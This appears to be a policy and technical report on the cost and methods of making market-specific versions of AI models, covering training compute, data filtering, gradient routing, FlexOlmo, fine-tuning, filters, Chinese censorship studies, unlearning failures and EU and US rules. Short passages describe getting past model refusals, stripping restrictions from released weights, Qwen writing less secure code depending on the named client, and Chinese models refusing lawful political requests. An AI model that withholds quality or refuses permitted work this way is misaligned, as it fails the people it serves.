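A developer could make a second version of a model without repeating all the work behind the first. Before the final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. This earlier work takes up most of the computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange.

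The final runs in these estimates include both pretraining and post-training. A second version could reuse the experiments, the code and the lessons from failed runs, so it should cost roughly as much as a final run. By these estimates, OpenAI could have made a second version of every model it released in 2024 for about $500 million, adding a tenth to its research computing bill. The actual cost might be somewhat higher, because a different set of training data can require a few new experiments.

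For a single model, Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, convert computing into dollars like this:

> cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip for an hour

Developers usually keep secret how many arithmetic operations they use to train a model, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

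Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which achieves 15% to 35% of that in pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At the midpoints of these ranges, 10²⁶ operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $250 million. At the extremes, the cost is $120 million or $560 million. A cluster of 50,000 chips would need about three months. The developer could therefore either launch the second version three months after the first or find another 50,000 chips and train both at once.

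By July 2026 the largest known training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. The same arithmetic puts its cost at about $1.3 billion. However, a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch's database, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart includes energy and hardware wear, whereas a rental price also includes the owner's profit, which probably explains part of the gap.

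A developer sells several models, and a rule on training data would affect all of them. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. If final runs took 10% to 23% of that, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, repeating them all to make a second version of each model would have cost $400 million to $900 million. That is 9% to 21% of Anthropic's revenue that year, which was about $4.5 billion.

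That share is probably falling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about seven times the 2025 rate. Its spending on computing is growing more slowly, about fourfold a year, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). If the cost of final runs also rose fourfold, duplicating them would take 5% to 11% of revenue in 2026. That is still several times the 1.2% that the developer in the worked example gained by splitting, so pretraining everything twice would make sense only if a rule seriously damaged the product.

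### How much of the work comes after pretraining

How much a developer saves by splitting a model only after pretraining depends on how it divides its computing between pretraining and post-training, and post-training has been growing.

Results published by Anthropic suggest that much of what customers pay for comes from post-training. Pretraining loss isolates the first stage because it measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Anthropic ran the tests in different configurations, so small differences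 mean little.

The cost of post-training varies widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that post-training had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, which it presented as a large budget. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pretraining. The model has to write long answers before it can learn from them, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak in this stage, about half as much as in pretraining. Suppose training used 10²⁶ operations, split equally between the two stages. Pretraining would cost about $125 million and reinforcement learning about $250 million. A developer that pretrained once and ran reinforcement learning twice would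 save only a third of the price of a full second run.

### What the developer has to repeat

A rule on data collection requires the earliest split. If a country forbids companies to copy certain material at all, the developer has to assemble a second dataset without it and keep records to prove the material was never included. It then has to repeat the filtering, pretraining, post-training and safety tests. It can reuse its software and the tasks it wrote for reinforcement learning, but it can't simply copy over the results of that learning, because post-training adjusts one particular set of weights.

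If the rule concerns filtering, both versions can start from the same collection of text. The developer sorts it once and leaves the restricted part out of one version's training data. Sorting takes little compute, but the developer still has to do everything from pretraining onwards twice.

A government could also regulate the pretraining run itself. If it required a log of the energy used, the developer could keep one log and show it to anyone who asked. A cap on the number of operations would be harder to satisfy, since no later adjustment can undo the computing already used. The developer would have to offer a smaller model in that country, which it may already have, because most developers sell several sizes.

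To split a model because of a rule on post-training, the developer repeats some or all of the reinforcement learning and the tests that follow. Fine-tuning for one country can be a small part of this work.

Siegmann and Anderljung treated an early fork as a reason to expect one version worldwide. However, the developer has some control over when the fork occurs during pretraining. It could train first on text that is lawful everywhere, save a copy of the weights, and add the disputed text only at the end. If all of that text is in the last tenth of the run, the developer repeats only a tenth of pretraining to make the second version. This works when a law bans some of the data, but it would be less useful if a law set requirements for the whole dataset, such as that it represent a country's population.

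Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also save money. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A developer could likewise train its restricted model on answers from its unrestricted one. But those answers would contain some of what the unrestricted model learned from the disputed text, so a regulator concerned about where knowledge came from might not accept the result.

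### Filtering dangerous knowledge from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They pretrained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without the dangerous material. To remove that material, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms and used a small classifier to decide which of those to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

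The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training safeguards. This resistance matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a customer in the strict market could otherwise easily undo the difference between the versions.

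The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool, so a company selling a filtered model in one country would also have to control what the model's search tool returned there.

Filtering alone does not remove the need for a second run. *Deep Ignorance* is in effect a study with several early forks, which were affordable because the models were small. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, which would cost about $60,000 by Denain and Wu's formula. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs more than 4,000 times as much computing as one of these models.

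Frontier developers filter their training data for all users, not market by market. OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it had screened the pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge using filters first built for GPT-4o. Users in every country could download the same weights. When leaving something out reduces performance only slightly, a developer has no reason to train a version that includes it.

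### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A drug company, for example, might want the virology knowledge that a government wants kept from the public. Gradient routing aims to produce both a model with such knowledge and one without it in a single training run, by making the network store chosen knowledge in a known place.

In ordinary training, any text can alter any weight. After each batch of text, the software calculates how to change every weight to improve the model's predictions, and these proposed changes are called gradients. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) labelled text on a chosen subject and blocked some of the changes it would have caused. Text on that subject then mainly altered a region of the network they had set aside for it. When they deleted that region after training, the model lost much of its ability on the subject. The largest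 language model they trained had about 0.7 billion parameters.

The method can work even when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved region starts to specialise in virology, the network tends to use it for unlabelled virology as well, so more of the learning takes place there. Filtering does not compensate for missed documents in this way, because any document the filter misses goes into the training data like any other.

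In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter variant, selective gradient masking, in which labelled text changes only the reserved weights. In one experiment they trained small models on stories in two languages and then removed one language. In another they trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

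The method would let a developer pretrain once, keep the complete model for one market and delete the reserved weights for another. But the developer has to choose which subject to reserve weights for before training starts, so the method doesn't help with a law passed a year later. Without those weights, the model may also be slightly worse at everything else.

Whether deleting weights satisfies a law also depends on what the law restricts. If a government wants to keep knowledge of how to make a pathogen out of a model, deleting the right weights may be enough. If it forbids training on a certain book, deletion may come too late, because the developer has already used the book. The remaining weights were also trained alongside the reserved ones and may have adapted to them, so a rightsholder could reasonably argue that the whole model had benefited from the book.

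### Modules trained apart

When a rule concerns the source of the data, the safer approach is to train the shared part of the model without the disputed text. Min, Gururangan and colleagues proposed this in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore that the model could search while answering.

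The model either retrieved passages similar to its input and used them to adjust its prediction of the next word, or took a retrieved passage as part of its input. On subjects that the licensed text covered poorly, the datastore closed about 90% of the performance gap with a model trained on a much broader collection, most of it legally risky. An author who objected could have a work deleted from the datastore without any retraining. A company could likewise leave the whole datastore out of its service in one country.

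That 90% refers to how well the model predicted text. The Claude and GPT figures show that models with similar prediction scores can differ widely in what they can do, so the 90% may overstate how well a datastore substitutes for training. A datastore works best for facts and wording, and it is less clear that it works for a skill such as programming. Searching it also slows the model down. Because the datastore contains actual copies of the works, copyright duties may apply to it more clearly than to weights.

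*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2025) introduces a model that puts the disputed material into weights the developer can leave out. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it has several parallel blocks of weights (the experts) and a router that decides which of them handle each token. Experts normally come to depend on one another because they are trained together, so developers can't cleanly remove just one.

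FlexOlmo avoids this by training each expert separately, starting from a model trained on public data. The owner of a private dataset takes a copy of that model and trains a new expert alongside the public one, whose weights stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the experts can be combined later even though none was trained on another's private data. Each expert also comes with its own small part of the router, which the developer can add or remove along with the expert.

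The largest FlexOlmo model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for any one token. Across 31 tests, adding the separately trained experts improved on the public model by 41% on average, in relative terms. FlexOlmo also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10%. The developer can leave an expert out without training the model further. The combined model takes more computing to run because it activates nearly three times as many parameters as the public model it was built from, which had only about 7 billion.

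### One collection of books under two laws

Suppose a developer owns digital copies of a large collection of books that makes up 5% of its training text. Country A lets companies train on the books, but Country B bars both training on them and selling any model trained on them, wherever the training took place. The amounts that follow are again invented. One model costs $300 million to train, and the developer could leave the books out and sell that model in both countries.

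If the developer wants to use the books in country A, it can train a second model from scratch. It can also save the books for the last tenth of pretraining and fork the model at that point. Or it can put them in a module like a FlexOlmo expert and attach the module only in country A. We assume that training the module costs twice as much as training on the same text in an ordinary run, because the shared model has to run alongside it.

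| How the developer splits the model | Extra cost if pretraining is $250 million and post-training $50 million | Extra cost if each is $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full second run | $300 million | $300 million |
| Fork for the last tenth of pretraining | $75 million | $165 million |
| Module, with one round of post-training | $25 million | $15 million |
| Module, with post-training repeated | $75 million | $165 million |

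If the books added 0.5% to $10 billion of revenue in country A and others like it, the developer would gain $50 million. In both columns, only a module with a single round of post-training would cost less than that. A cheaper way to split pretraining is therefore of limited use if the developer has to repeat post-training.

One round of post-training may not be enough. If the developer attaches the module during post-training, the shared weights learn from answers that draw on the books, and country B could object. If the developer leaves the module off, the shared weights don't learn from those answers, but they still change, so the module may no longer fit them as well. A light round of post-training might not affect the fit much, but months of reinforcement learning could, and the developer might then need a second round to repair it.

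The developer would also have to test both versions for safety, and the one with the module would cost more to run. A full second run avoids these technical doubts and gives country B the simplest evidence, a complete list of training data without the books.

### From small models to the frontier

The most convincing evidence for these methods comes from models small enough for a university to train. Selective gradient masking worked at 254 million parameters, gradient routing at about 0.7 billion, SILO at 1.3 billion and filtering at 6.9 billion. FlexOlmo is larger only because it combines several models of about 7 billion parameters each.

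Greater scale could make splitting a model more or less effective. In the experiments with two languages, less of the restricted knowledge leaked into the shared weights as the models grew. But larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn more from a few documents that escape the filter. A model that reasons well might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology it still has. None of these experiments included reinforcement learning on the scale that frontier developers now use.

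There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer pretraining the same model twice to satisfy two countries' laws. This is fairly weak evidence of what companies do internally. Developers usually keep even their computing use secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A version for one country would be harder to hide than computing use, though, because customers would notice that its knowledge differed.

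Developers already sell models of several sizes and generations at the same time, so if pretraining does split by market, the split may start without a deliberate second run. A developer that wanted to train its next model on data that a strict country forbids could keep selling its previous model there. It would need a second run only when customers there stopped accepting the older model.

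## Changing a trained model for one country

A developer can give two countries noticeably different models without changing pretraining. It can adjust the finished weights, attach a small set of extra weights, give the model different instructions, screen questions and answers, or send some requests to another model. These are all late forks, and most are cheap. Governments already ask for such changes, so there is much more evidence about how they work than about splitting pretraining.

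### Five ways to make a regional version

Fine-tuning continues post-training on examples chosen for one country, such as questions about its politics paired with answers its government will accept. This slightly changes the existing weights and produces a second full copy of the model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that fine-tuning modifies a working model instead of building a new one, and that whoever does it need not know how the original was made. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. Its new behavior is fairly reliable on questions that resemble the examples and less reliable on others.

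A cheaper variant freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, each large grid of weights gets an add-on that is the product of two narrow grids. A grid with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights. Two narrow grids, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000, hold 320,000 in total, or about 0.3% as many. The developer can keep one copy of the main model in memory and switch the add-on for each request, so 20 regional versions take little more memory than one. Anyone who removes the add-on gets the original model back.

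A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's question, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can write one for a new country in an afternoon, and each request then takes slightly more computing because the model has to process a few hundred extra words. This is the least dependable method, because the model may misapply the instruction and a persistent user can sometimes get the model to ignore it.

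System prompts may have side effects too. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote more or less secure code depending on the client named in the system prompt. The news site anoni.net had found no independent replication by November 1, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). If the result holds, an instruction that mentions a country could change answers unrelated to that country's law.

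Filters check the question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it. A small screening program needs far less computing than the model, and the company can update a list of banned words within minutes. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how well this works in five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeated the process five times, and recorded the traffic between the chatbot's servers and their own computer.

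Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14. Filters on questions were very consistent, with four of the five services blocking the same ones in every run. Filters on answers were much less consistent, and only 29 of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer did so in all five runs, probably because a model words its answer differently each time.

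The traffic also showed that the model itself answered normally when the researchers asked who leads China. Qwen's server sent a full reply naming Xi Jinping, and the filter then replaced it on the page with an error message.

The last method is routing, in which software sends certain requests to a different model. Apple has split its product this way by choosing different suppliers. In many countries an iPhone can pass a difficult request to ChatGPT, but China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen his company to supply AI for iPhones sold in China. Bloomberg reported that Apple also planned to keep its own models on Chinese phones and filter their output with a layer of Alibaba software. Routing requires a second supply contract and engineering to make two models work in one product. It is the most thorough of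 the five methods because the first model contributes nothing to the answer, but the Chinese customer gets a product of different quality.

Whatever the method, testing a changed model can cost more than making the change. A developer with four models, ten regional versions of each and six updates a year would have to test 240 releases annually. Developers therefore have some reason to limit the number of versions, even when each is cheap to make.

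### Chinese content rules in models

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 15, 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or undermines national unity. Before launch, a company whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not in themselves require a Chinese company to restrict what it offers abroad.

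Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared models from China with others by putting 145 political questions to nine models, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

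The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

In a more controlled test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

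| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from Chinese developers | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four models from US developers | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Chinese models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help state an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors reacted more to calls for collective action than to criticism. American models were also more cautious about China, though much less so. The experiment cannot show at which stage of development either pattern arose.

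As Liu and colleagues put it, a restriction in the serving software applies only to the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights goes with every copy. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found examples of both in *R1dacted*. They collected 10,030 questions that R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, declined or answered with a party line even when the researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the same questions when run privately, but was much stricter on Alibaba's own website.

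Alibaba had in effect split QwQ, since the restrictions applied on its website but were mostly absent from the downloadable weights. Later Alibaba models seem to have more of the restrictions in their weights. In October 2026, Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and published an altered version with the restrictions removed. Altering the model would have been pointless if the restrictions had been only on Alibaba's servers. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reported that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of the 967 sensitive topics in a benchmark from the German company Aleph Alpha.

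Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that China would struggle to produce a de facto effect of its own, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market. They allowed for an exception when Chinese companies export their products, and R1 fits it well. Someone in Brazil who downloads R1 gets answers shaped to suit the Chinese government, although no Brazilian law requires this.

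Hosted services showed the same pattern, even though a company can easily switch a filter off for one country. In February 2025, a few weeks before its main measurements, Ablove's team tested the same five services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found identical blocking in all three, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading internet censorship. So a company may not split its service by market even when it easily could. The Chinese companies may have had too few foreign customers asking about politics to bother, or they may have feared trouble at home over what their chatbots told foreigners.

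Language can serve as a rough substitute for location. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about political figures especially often in Russian. One set of weights can contain several national behaviours, but dividing them by language is crude because a Chinese speaker in Singapore gets the behaviour meant for users in China.

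Such differences can also arise without anyone choosing them. Two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports evidence in *Nature* that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China.

### What Perplexity changed in R1

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then built a program to detect questions about these topics in several languages, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. It also assembled 40,000 prompts for further training. Perplexity did not disclose the source of the answers used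 in training, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

Perplexity did not publish the cost, but the computing was probably cheap. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. If each of the 40,000 examples was 2,000 tokens long and Perplexity trained on all of them three times, the training covered 240 million tokens and took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. By the formula Denain and Wu use, this takes roughly 60 chip-hours and costs less than $200. Even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, it would cost under $2,000. Perplexity must have spent far more on the experts, the answers and the tests. Confining a national rule on a few hundred topics to one country may therefore cost much less than the $20 million assumed for separate post-training in the worked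 example.

Perplexity checked the result with more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, using human reviewers and AI judges to look for evasive replies. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed on a par with the original. Outside tests by Naseh and colleagues partly confirmed that the change had worked, as R1 1776 refused none of their 10,030 questions.

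Its answers were not always better, however. The same team took 600 of the questions and compared R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by getting past its refusals. Two OpenAI models judged the original more accurate, one in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 had described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, marked both claims as false. AI judges make mistakes too, but the result is plausible. Fine-tuning on 40,000 prompts can more easily teach a model to answer than teach it the facts, and a model trained to always answer may invent what it does not know.

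Others have found Chinese restrictions harder to remove. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes developers who built on Chinese models and struggled to remove the state's guidance. A slanted choice of facts is harder to notice than a refusal, which developers can easily detect and train away.

Evidence on distillation is also mixed. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said that evidence showed they existed. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's restrictions pass to models distilled from it. Much may depend on which answers the new model learns from. When Naseh's team deliberately trained restrictions into a model, it gave censored answers to 98.5% of test questions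 if the training examples all used one fixed refusal, and to 82% if the same number of examples had no fixed wording.

### ChatGPT for Estonia and the Emirates

American developers have begun to offer regional versions themselves. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which set out a plan to adapt one global model to individual countries. The company was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

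OpenAI also barred every version from helping with persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation. In products it offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, users must be told in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. The previous autumn, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour, had barred localisation from overriding its binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance".

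On the day OpenAI published its plan, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described a harder case. OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati technology group, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Everyone else in the country would keep the global ChatGPT, which would show a notice where Emirati law blocked an answer.

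A slanted government version might not break OpenAI's published promises, because the promise about the balance of facts covers products offered directly to consumers. The ban on large-scale manipulation applies everywhere, but whether a chatbot that favours the monarchy would breach it depends on how OpenAI interprets it. The details were still under discussion in February 2026.

OpenAI does not retrain its models for such projects, because that would cost too much. It uses post-training, which for a dialect can mean drawing on language samples already in the pretraining data. A developer may also split a model by customer within one country, as in the Emirati plan, which uses fine-tuning for the government and filters for the public.

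### When one country requires what another forbids

A developer can sell one version of a model everywhere if, for any given question, at least one answer is legal in every country. The usual account of how strict rules spread assumes that one version can meet this condition. When laws only forbid things, a polite refusal is usually legal everywhere, and the strictest version is the one that refuses whatever any country bans. But when a law requires a particular kind of answer, there may be no answer that is legal in every country. In that case, the developer must split the model or give up a market.

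American procurement rules come close to such a requirement. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and stay politically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

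If a user asks what the Chinese army did in Beijing in June 1989, a full answer would almost certainly break the Interim Measures, which Liu and colleagues still treated as the governing rules in September 2026. A party-line answer would fail the American requirement for historical accuracy. Refusing is less clearly a breach, since the order does not explicitly ban refusals, but an agency could reasonably reject a model that systematically declined to discuss well-documented events.

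China limits refusals as well. Under a 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5% of another set on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. So a developer cannot satisfy the regulator with a model that refuses all questions about China.

The American order covers only what the government buys, so it does not oblige a developer to change the model it sells to the public. It also lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which makes it easier to comply by adapting a model after training. Few companies face both the American and Chinese rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and American agencies are unlikely to buy from DeepSeek. The conflict between the rules has so far mostly kept developers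 out of each other's markets. Apple, which sells phones in both countries, had to find a second AI supplier.

Fine-tuning might not be enough for an American developer that wanted to enter China, because the Interim Measures also require lawful training data. The regulator reported that the Chinese developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign in 2025. If the authorities applied the data requirement strictly to a foreign model, its developer would need the much more expensive early fork.

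### What stays in the weights

A law can limit a model's outputs or the information it contains. Late forks are well suited to limits on outputs, but they are a doubtful way to comply with limits on contents, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the final answers for 99 heavily censored topics and finds that, in nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words related to the sensitive subject. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) nevertheless warns against picturing R1's censorship as a thin mask over a neutral model, because post-training had changed the weights, and changing them back took more training or direct editing.

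Unlearning methods are meant to go further by removing chosen knowledge from a finished model. Question-and-answer tests alone tend to make these methods look more successful than they are. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning on these other facts without being retrained on them, so most of the information had evidently remained in the weights.

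Removed knowledge can also return by accident. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that before this compression, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After it, they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased much of the change. A developer that unlearned something for one country and then compressed the model could break the law without noticing.

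These failures matter less for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Users cannot retrain or compress the weights, and the developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs and correct mistakes within hours. A government that wants to keep certain answers from the public may well find this sufficient. If the weights can be downloaded, someone can undo a fork made after pretraining, as Perplexity did with R1. The experiments with filtered biology data found that dangerous knowledge is much harder to restore in models that were never trained on it, but to make such a model for a single country, the developer has to split the model during pretraining.

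The developer would also have trouble proving that it had complied with a rule about the weights themselves. A regulator can ask a model thousands of questions and still not know whether the forbidden knowledge is gone or just hidden. Records of the training data would be better evidence, but a model that started as a copy of the unrestricted one has the same pretraining records.

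## Rules that follow the training run into every market

Fine-tuned regional versions of a model all share one pretraining run, so a law about that run affects every version. How far a legal duty reaches depends largely on what it regulates. Some duties concern training, including which text the developer collected and whether it had the right to use it. Others concern what the finished model can do and who can obtain its weights. A government can also regulate the company's conduct, for example by requiring it to publish a safety plan, or regulate the service that a particular user sees.

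The main laws here are the EU's AI Act and GDPR, California's SB 53 on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and New York's similar RAISE Act. The table gives the expected reach based on the cost of splitting a model, but developers may act differently.

| Duty | Attaches to | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Respect copyright opt-outs when collecting text (AI Act) | Training | Every market where the developer sells the model, unless it pays for a second pretraining run |
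| Have a legal basis for using personal data (GDPR) | Training | Every market if the developer removes the data before training, but only Europe if a filter is enough |
| Publish a summary of the training content (AI Act) | Training | Readers everywhere, although the model itself need not change |
| Protect the weights from theft (AI Act) | Weights | Every place where the developer keeps a copy |
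| Test for and reduce the most serious risks (AI Act) | Weights and service | Test results are useful everywhere, but some safeguards can be limited to Europe |
| Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Company | All the company's models that the law covers, wherever it sells them |
| Tell people they are talking to a machine (AI Act) | Service | Users in the EU |

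### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a model and sells it under its own name is a provider. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

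Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of such a model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. If it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, it usually doesn't have to provide the documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

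The copyright policy affects training most directly. EU law lets people copy works for "text and data mining", and Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that lawyers widely view this exception as covering AI training. Rightsholders can opt out, for instance through instructions to crawlers on their websites, and providers must have a policy for identifying and respecting those opt-outs. Providers can best do this while collecting the text, since methods for making a trained model unlearn it are unreliable.

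Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious, large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, pretraining at that scale costs about $25 million, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much computing. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk after a model has been classified.

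Providers have to count the computing used for pretraining, for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data, including samples they threw away. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers set aside computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins. An American company that intends to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to tell the Commission about a training run in Texas before it starts, though it does not need permission to start. The notice includes the estimated number of operations and the method of calculation.

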